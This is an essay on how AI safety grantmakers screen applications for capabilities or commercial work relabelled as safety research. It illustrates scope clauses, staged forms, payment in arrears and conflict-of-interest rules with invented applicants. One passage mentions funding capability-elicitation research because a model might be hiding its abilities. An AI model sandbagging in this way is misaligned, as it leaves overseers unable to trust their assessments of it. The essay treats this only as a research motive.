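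A third possibility, which Alexander leaves out, is that quick common-sense grantmaking could do good on average and still back a few projects that better-informed funders had avoided for good reasons. If those funders shared their reasons, others would avoid some of these mistakes. Sharing only the refusal would help much less, since other funders might then refuse the unusual projects too, and one funder's decision would settle the outcome even in a field of ten.

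## Screening practices used and proposed

Funders can get better at screening out relabeled work by changing what they ask applicants, in what order, and when they pay. The practices below date from 2022 to 2025, before Anthropic's listing, so they were designed for a field with much less money. This section uses the chatbot founder, the professor who shrinks neural networks for phones, the two researchers who drift and the instruction-following team as examples of what each practice can catch.

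### Scope clauses

A scope clause lists the kinds of work a funder will not pay for. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation, has an unusually specific one. The programme offered $20 million over two years, and Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, paid part of the cost. NSF refused four kinds of proposals:

- applications of existing machine learning methods that ignored safety characteristics, such as robustness and rare extreme events
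- work on machine learning systems that did not also focus on their safety
- work that increased safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics unrelated to safety"
- research on securing systems against adversaries

The third exclusion covers systems that are safer only because they perform better. NSF would have refused a proposal to make a delivery van's vision system more accurate, even if the team argued, perhaps correctly, that a more accurate van hits fewer people. A team working on detecting pedestrians in heavy snow would have had a better chance, because NSF wanted systems that cope with unusual conditions.

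*$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, an online announcement of the programme, quoted this exclusion. One reader took it as a ban on research with large side effects on capabilities, but another replied that it was narrower. The exclusion depends only on how a project improves safety, so a project could still be in scope if it made a model more aware of its own situation, or produced a tool that helps capabilities researchers more than safety researchers.

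Two years after NSF's call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) set aside roughly $40 million for technical safety research. A companion guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), described 21 research areas. Neither document contained a general exclusion like NSF's, but each area had its own criteria, and in two areas these served a similar purpose.

For research on jailbreaks and other misbehaviour, Open Philanthropy wanted cases where a model competently pursues a harmful goal rather than merely hallucinating or misunderstanding. It expected hallucinations and misunderstandings to fade as developers made models more capable in general. For research on small models that do most of their reasoning in readable text, it wanted applicants to go further than companies already had a commercial reason to.

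The table applies both sets of rules to four invented proposals.

| Proposed work | NSF, 2023 | Open Philanthropy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A more accurate driving system, expected to crash less | Out of scope | In none of the listed areas |
| A driving system that copes with heavy snow | In scope, if the safety claim is precise | In none of the listed areas |
| Finding prompts that make an AI agent carry out a harmful plan | Probably out of scope, as work on adversaries | One of its favourite areas |
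| Finding questions on which a chatbot makes things up | Depends on whether the focus is safety or accuracy | Ineligible as jailbreak research |

The third row shows how a scope clause can exclude good work. In 2023 Open Philanthropy helped pay for a programme that refused research on adversaries, and in 2025 it marked jailbreaks as a priority. A general ban on raising capabilities would also have excluded research Open Philanthropy wanted in 2025 on better ways to find out the most a model can do. Safety testers need to know this in case a model is hiding its abilities. But Open Philanthropy acknowledged that strong versions of these methods could make a model more capable, for example by removing noise from its internal numbers.

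Scope clauses work best against people like the professor, provided the reviewer reads her methods as well as her introduction. They do little to stop the chatbot founder, who can write whatever the clause requires, and nothing to prevent drift, which happens later. They also can't settle disagreements about what counts as safety. According to GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects in the first year. NSF listed a Princeton project to monitor self-driving cars and home robots, and another on keeping power systems stable during rare events. Both are safety research in the ordinary sense, but a donor who worries about human extinction might not have meant to fund either.

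Reviewers also need enough expertise to apply the clause. Open Philanthropy set a high bar for three research areas, including new model designs that are easier to understand, and warned that it "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals" in those areas. This is an honest response to a shortage of expertise, but it most disadvantages applicants with unusual ideas.

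### Written justification

Funders can also require applicants to explain how their work would reduce a risk. NSF required four labeled sections covering the system's components, why its safety matters, a safety plan, and a validation plan. Applicants had to describe the safety property in plain language, list the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would test it. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked any of these sections. For projects above $800,000, it also required an experiment on an actual system.

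An administrator can check for a missing section in minutes. Judging the content takes longer, but the evaluator has something definite to look for. The professor would have to name the safety property that her smaller networks have and describe a test for it. The chatbot founder would have to explain what his benchmark measures and how he would know if it failed.

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a more detailed set of questions in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), as a worksheet for researchers to attach to their papers. A funder could put the same questions on an application form. Researchers describe which hazards or failures their work directly affects, which contributing factors it affects indirectly, and a future scenario in which it could prevent a sudden, large loss of life. They also tick boxes to admit weaknesses, such as results that depend on strong theoretical assumptions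 or a method that relies heavily on human supervision.

Researchers tick one of these boxes, on competitive pressure, if their approach strongly trades off against general capabilities or economic usefulness. This is a weakness because companies are less likely to adopt a safety method that makes their products worse. But a commercial project relabelled as safety work would do well on this question. The professor could truthfully leave the box blank, since phone companies already want her networks, while someone developing a slow and expensive way to monitor AI agents would have to tick it. A funder who added up the ticks would favour the professor. The paper also gives steps for analysing side effects on capabilities, so a funder would need to use both the boxes and these steps.

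One critic expected researchers to treat such worksheets as box-ticking, and argued that almost any AI paper could pass. The worksheets are abstract enough that an author can usually find some scenario in which the work reduces the risk of catastrophe. The critic pointed to a paper whose method, according to its worksheet, could help political leaders settle factual questions in a turbulent world, which could be true but could also be true of a search engine.

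Applicants can write a plausible scenario linking their work to safety even when the link is weak, and language models have made this problem worse because they can write one in seconds. A written justification is more useful if it commits the applicant to something, such as a result that would show the approach had failed. Even then, requiring written justifications can hurt honest applicants. A theorist may have no test to offer, and a careful researcher may admit that the link to safety is weak when a less careful one would not.

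It does help when reviewers honestly disagree, because they can see exactly where they differ and the funder can decide which reviewer to believe.

### Staged applications

In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy first asked applicants for a 300-word expression of interest. It expected to reply within two weeks and then invite promising applicants to send their research plans, organisational structure, timeline and budget. For a small grant, this information and a short video call would usually be enough. Larger grants required more discussion, and the bar was higher for new organisations.

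Asking for a short form before a full application mainly saves time. If 1,000 people apply and each full application takes three hours to read, a funder needs 3,000 hours. If it spends ten minutes on each of 1,000 short forms and invites 200 full applications, it needs about 770 hours. The other 800 applicants also avoid writing a long proposal that would have failed.

However, the short form does little to detect relabeling. An honest researcher and the professor might write almost the same 300 words, because the form has room for little more than the introduction, which is the part she changed. Open Philanthropy encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure, partly to learn how much demand there was. That made sense in early 2025, when it wanted more good applicants, but the same invitation in a boom could bring in many more weak ones. A funder could reduce the problem by asking for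 one sentence on why the work matters and using the rest of the 300 words for what the applicant will do and measure.

A reply under *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* listed common failings in applications. Some applicants had not read the eligibility criteria. Others had not explained how their project differed from earlier work, or did not seem to understand that work. Screening for these failings would catch careless applicants who relabel other work as AI safety, but it would also count against a good biologist or economist who is new to the field and doesn't yet know which papers to read.

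Applicants to the Challenge Fund of the UK government's AI Security Institute, which opened in March 2025, first sent an eligibility statement and an expression of interest, according to the institute's *Grants*. Shortlisted applicants then worked with a "research sponsor" from the institute, typically for about two weeks, to improve their full applications. Open Philanthropy also asked some applicants to revise their expressions of interest, and kept its form open for three months after the deadline so that they could.

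With coaching, a funder loses fewer good applicants to bad writing. Coaching could also teach the professor to relabel her work more convincingly, but two weeks of talking to a specialist are much harder to fake than 300 words. The sponsor might also persuade her to add a real safety experiment, which would change her research as well as her introduction, as the funder wanted. Coaching takes up the specialist's time, which is scarcest in a boom.

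### Checks on people

Some checks exclude applicants because of who they are. NSF accepted proposals only from US universities and nonprofits, and the Challenge Fund only from academic institutions and nonprofits. These rules exclude the chatbot founder's company, unless he sets up a nonprofit, but they also exclude honest start-ups and talented people working alone. Open Philanthropy's call was more open and encouraged applications from people who had "barely thought about" its research areas.

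A track record helps show whether someone can do the work. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* listed track record among its criteria, along with theory of change (how the work is supposed to produce the result), strategic judgment, project risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. The technical call required applicants proposing entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent AI to have a record of progress in a difficult field with limited feedback.

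The chatbot founder would probably fail this check, because he has a failing company and no research. The professor would do very well, because her publications and references would confirm that she is an excellent engineer, but they would reveal little about whether her project is safety research. References are also less reliable in a small field, where the applicant, the referee and the grantmaker may all be friends.

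Interviews and work tests are harder to prepare for than a written form. A grantmaker could ask a founder which existing benchmark he finds least convincing and why, or what might be wrong with a short transcript of an AI agent. Someone who has spent months on the subject can answer without much preparation. But the weak link between MATS's application data and its mentors' later ratings suggests that interviews and work tests would help only modestly. Interviews also favour people who are fluent and confident in English.

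Critics have long complained that grantmakers rely on superficial signs of quality and on the opinions of people they know. In 2025 the head of a Washington group that lobbied for AI regulation made this complaint in detail. He had applied to several of the main AI safety funders without success, and he published their replies. Open Philanthropy had praised his group's policy ideas but doubted its political skill and lobbying record. It gave no scores and did not explain how it had weighed these points. An adviser to another funder had written of not being a Washington insider and mainly deferring to people who were.

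The lobbyist also looked up the staff of five large funders, mostly on LinkedIn, and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. He suggested that the funders learn from the homelessness services grants he had helped run in about 30 American counties. Reviewers scored each application against a written list of criteria. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, three for enrolling clients in health insurance, and two for helping them raise their incomes. A panel of independent judges scored the criteria that had no numerical measure, and the organisers averaged and published the scores.

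He had an obvious stake in the matter, and a rejection letter without scores doesn't prove that the funder had none. But one fund manager told him that no functional fund anywhere had formal criteria. The homelessness grants and the scoring lists he collected from several foundations are counterexamples.

A written scoring list makes favouritism harder because a grantmaker who wants to inflate a favoured applicant's score has to write down something false. The lobbyist would let grantmakers overrule the total if they explained why. Another grantmaker objected that applicants would aim for the points, for example by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff if the list rewarded meetings. The lobbyist answered that the list could also reward the quality of the meetings.

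The case for publishing a list of scoring criteria is more convincing for homeless shelters than for AI safety. A shelter more or less has to provide clean beds to get credit for them, while an applicant can get credit for "relevance to catastrophic risk" just by writing a paragraph. If funders published such a list before a boom, it could become a guide for relabelers. It would be safer to use the list for renewals, when reviewers can score what a group has done, and for criteria that are hard to fake, such as the results of a pilot experiment.

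### Checks on harm

A project can pass all these checks and still make AI more dangerous. In 2023 a would-be donor told the Long-Term Future Fund that they would have given $300,000 to $400,000 immediately had they not worried that AI safety was a front for advancing AI capabilities. Several of the fund's managers replied, explaining how they thought about this risk.

One fund manager said he could not promise that donations would do more good than harm. He doubted that anyone could be more than 60% or 70% sure that a particular action would improve the long-run future. He flagged possible harms when he reviewed his colleagues' grants, and thought the fund had handled them sensibly. However, the managers differed on how much weight to give to side effects on AI capabilities. The fund had not kept good track of past harm, and he could not have named its ten worst grants, but the fund was working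 on this.

Another manager was less worried. He argued that people connected with the AI safety community who had advanced capabilities had nearly always been trying to. The main exception he saw was some early applied work on RLHF, the training method that helped turn language models into products. He guessed that research aimed at a goal is about ten times as effective as research that advances it by accident. If so, a $400,000 safety grant would advance capabilities no more than $40,000 spent on them directly, which is trivial next to what AI companies spend.

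A single harmful grant can outweigh many good ones. For example, if 99 grants each do one unit of good and one does 150 units of harm, the net effect is harmful. Screening for harm therefore has to catch the rare project with very large side effects, and such projects may look the most promising at the start.

The fund's voting system gives some protection against relabeling. One manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, taking into account its benefits, drawbacks and cost. Other managers may score it too, and the fund makes the grant if the average reaches a threshold. That threshold was once between 2.0 and 2.5, and had risen to 2.9 when the fund described the system.

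Under this system, a single objection matters most when few people vote. If two managers give a project +4 and a third gives it −2 because of its effect on capabilities, the average is 2.0 and the fund rejects the project. If five managers give +4 and a sixth gives −2, the average is 3.0 and the fund approves it, even though the objection is just as strong. A fund worried about rare disasters could require an answer to any strongly negative score, whatever the average.

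The instruction-following team is the most likely of the four to fail this screen. Whether refusing it would be a mistake depends on which reviewer is right about the effect of better products. The chatbot founder's benchmark would probably pass, because a useless test harms nobody directly. The two researchers who later drift would also pass, because their plan is harmless when they apply. A cautious fund would also lose some valuable work, since research that reveals how models behave often helps people improve them. The less worried manager pointed out another drawback of refusing people, which is that some researchers who could not get independent funding were interviewing for capabilities teams at Anthropic, because those jobs were available and seemed close to safety.

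### Payment, renewal and prizes

Funders have more power before they pay than afterwards. The AI Security Institute uses this power in its Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project. The institute normally pays each month for work already done, and only if the researchers have sent reports on agreed milestones. The researchers also attend regular progress meetings. In exceptional cases, the institute may make one payment in advance.

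A £180,000 grant over a year would be paid at £15,000 a month. If the chatbot founder had got this far and produced nothing, the institute could stop after losing little or no money. With an ordinary grant paid at the start, he could have spent the full £180,000. Regular meetings are also one of the few checks that can catch a project drifting from its original aim. Eight months into their project, the two researchers would have to explain why they were choosing training data for a coding model instead of looking for signs of false answers. The institute might approve the change, but it would know about it.

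Milestones measure whether people do what they promised, so they don't identify the professor, who promised small, fast networks and can deliver one every month. The milestone has to measure safety, and someone must work out how to do that correctly before the project begins. Payment in arrears also excludes groups without savings. If the institute took a month to approve each report, a team would need about £30,000 to cover its first two months. A university can afford this more easily than a new nonprofit with three staff.

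A funder can start with a smaller grant. For new approaches to superintelligent AI, Open Philanthropy expected to consider planning grants lasting three or six months. Recipients would develop their proposals, consult advisers, look for partners and, in rare cases, run a small pilot. This lets a funder learn about an unknown applicant cheaply, but an applicant with a family may not leave a secure job for three months of funding with no guarantee of more.

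Grant renewals give funders another chance to look for drift away from safety work. A useful renewal form would compare what the group promised with what it did and what it now proposes. Putting the group's original question next to its latest experiments would make any drift easier to see. But grantmakers are least likely to be strict at renewal, because they know the people by then and someone may lose a job if they refuse.

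Outsiders can help check whether grants support real safety work if funders publish reports on them. The Long-Term Future Fund has a public database of its grants and has published payout reports, and one of its managers invited doubtful donors to judge the fund by these records. One-line descriptions rarely reveal that a project is safety work in name only, so an entry would be more informative if it also recorded the result a year later. But grantees may avoid risky projects if a failure will be public, and some findings about dangerous AI abilities should not be published in full.

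Some people would go further and pay only for finished work, through prizes or retrospective grants. The funder would no longer pay for drift, and the founder would get nothing for an unfinished benchmark. But this could make the professor's kind of relabeling easier. Without promising anything, she could add two paragraphs about safety to a paper she published three years ago and enter it. Even if the paper turned out to be useful, the prize would have paid for work that already existed.

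A prize for a specific result avoids the need to judge entrants' motives or vocabulary. For example, the organisers could hide faults in 50 neural networks and pay whoever finds the most. But few problems in AI safety have answers that are so easy to check, and entrants have to fund their own work. If six months of work costs a researcher $60,000, a $500,000 prize is worth attempting only if the chance of winning is above 12%. Even with those odds, most people could not afford to lose the $60,000.

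### Conflicts of interest and shared information

None of these checks works well if the person applying them has a reason to overlook relabeling. NSF barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, which were helping to fund its programme, from taking any part in proposals, including as unpaid collaborators or by writing letters of support. Applicants also had to list everyone involved in a project so that NSF could choose reviewers without close ties to the project.

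Such a rule stops a funder's employee from vouching for a friend, but it is harder to apply in a field with so few evaluators. In the 2023 discussion, one Long-Term Future Fund manager said he probably had the most direct ties to Anthropic and OpenAI of anyone at the fund, through his work at the testing group now called METR. He had also done more of the fund's recent AI safety evaluations than anyone else. He had turned down a job at Anthropic, so there is no reason to think he was biased in its favour. But a strict rule against such ties would have removed the evaluator who did the most work and perhaps knew the most about it.

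A narrower rule might exclude fewer experts. Evaluators could declare any shares, job offers and close friendships, and stay out of decisions that directly affect those companies or people. For example, an evaluator who owns Anthropic shares could still judge the professor's application, but not a proposal to investigate Anthropic's safety claims. This rule would not help when the donor owns the shares and makes the decision alone, so she would have to let someone else choose.

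Funders can also save one another work by sharing what they know. The Long-Term Future Fund has sometimes been unable to make a grant for legal or public relations reasons, and its managers have introduced the most promising of those applicants to other funders. A note that a group took money and never delivered its benchmark would also be very useful to the next funder, but a note that a grantmaker found someone unimpressive might hurt that person's chances of funding for years. Funders could limit the notes to facts and reasons, and let applicants see and answer them.

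### One proposal from beginning to end

No funder uses all these practices, but the professor's application can show how they would work together. She asks for $480,000 over two years to make her neural networks smaller.

She first faces a scope clause like NSF's. A quick reader lets her through because she claims that her networks are easier to inspect, not that better performance makes them safer. NSF's call listed inspection as a way to improve safety. Her 300-word expression of interest also succeeds. It is clear and plausible, and consists mostly of the two paragraphs she wrote for the purpose.

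The professor meets her first real difficulty at the full application. Open Philanthropy's area for more transparent model designs required applicants to check whether a new model was easier to understand than existing ones, for instance by trying the same inspection method on both. She plans to measure only size, speed and accuracy. When the grantmaker points this out, she adds a test. She will hide the same kind of fault in 20 of her small networks and 20 ordinary ones, then compare how many faults a group of inspectors finds in each set. The test costs $10,000, or about 2% of her budget. The application now meets the requirement, although the rest of the money still pays for the old project.

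Her excellent references make matters worse, because they incline the grantmaker to trust her. An interview is more revealing. The grantmaker asks what she would change if inspectors did no better on the small networks, and she answers honestly that she would carry on. He then asks to see her last application on the same subject, which she sent to the telecoms company, and finds that it describes the same experiments.

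The grantmaker could refuse at this point, but the applicant's claim might be true, and nobody seems to have tested it properly. The check on harm is inconclusive because one reviewer worries that smaller models will spread AI to more devices, while another thinks phone companies will do this anyway. So the grantmaker offers $60,000 for three months, paid monthly in arrears, to do only the inspection test and do it well.

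If inspectors find the fault in 18 of the 20 small networks and 9 of the 20 ordinary ones, the professor was right, and her engineering deserves a safety funder's attention whatever her reasons for applying. If they find it in 12 and 11, the funder has no good evidence for her claim and can stop there, saving $420,000. A test this small could still miss a moderate advantage, so she might reasonably ask for a larger one.

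The applicant may also turn down the smaller grant of $60,000. It is useful only to someone who wants to know whether small networks are easier to inspect, and she wanted funding for two more years of making them smaller. If she declines, she can send her polished application, with its strong references and new paragraph about inspection, to an Anthropic employee who has just sold some shares. Unless he asks which funders have already seen it, he will know less about the project than the grantmaker who made the offer.
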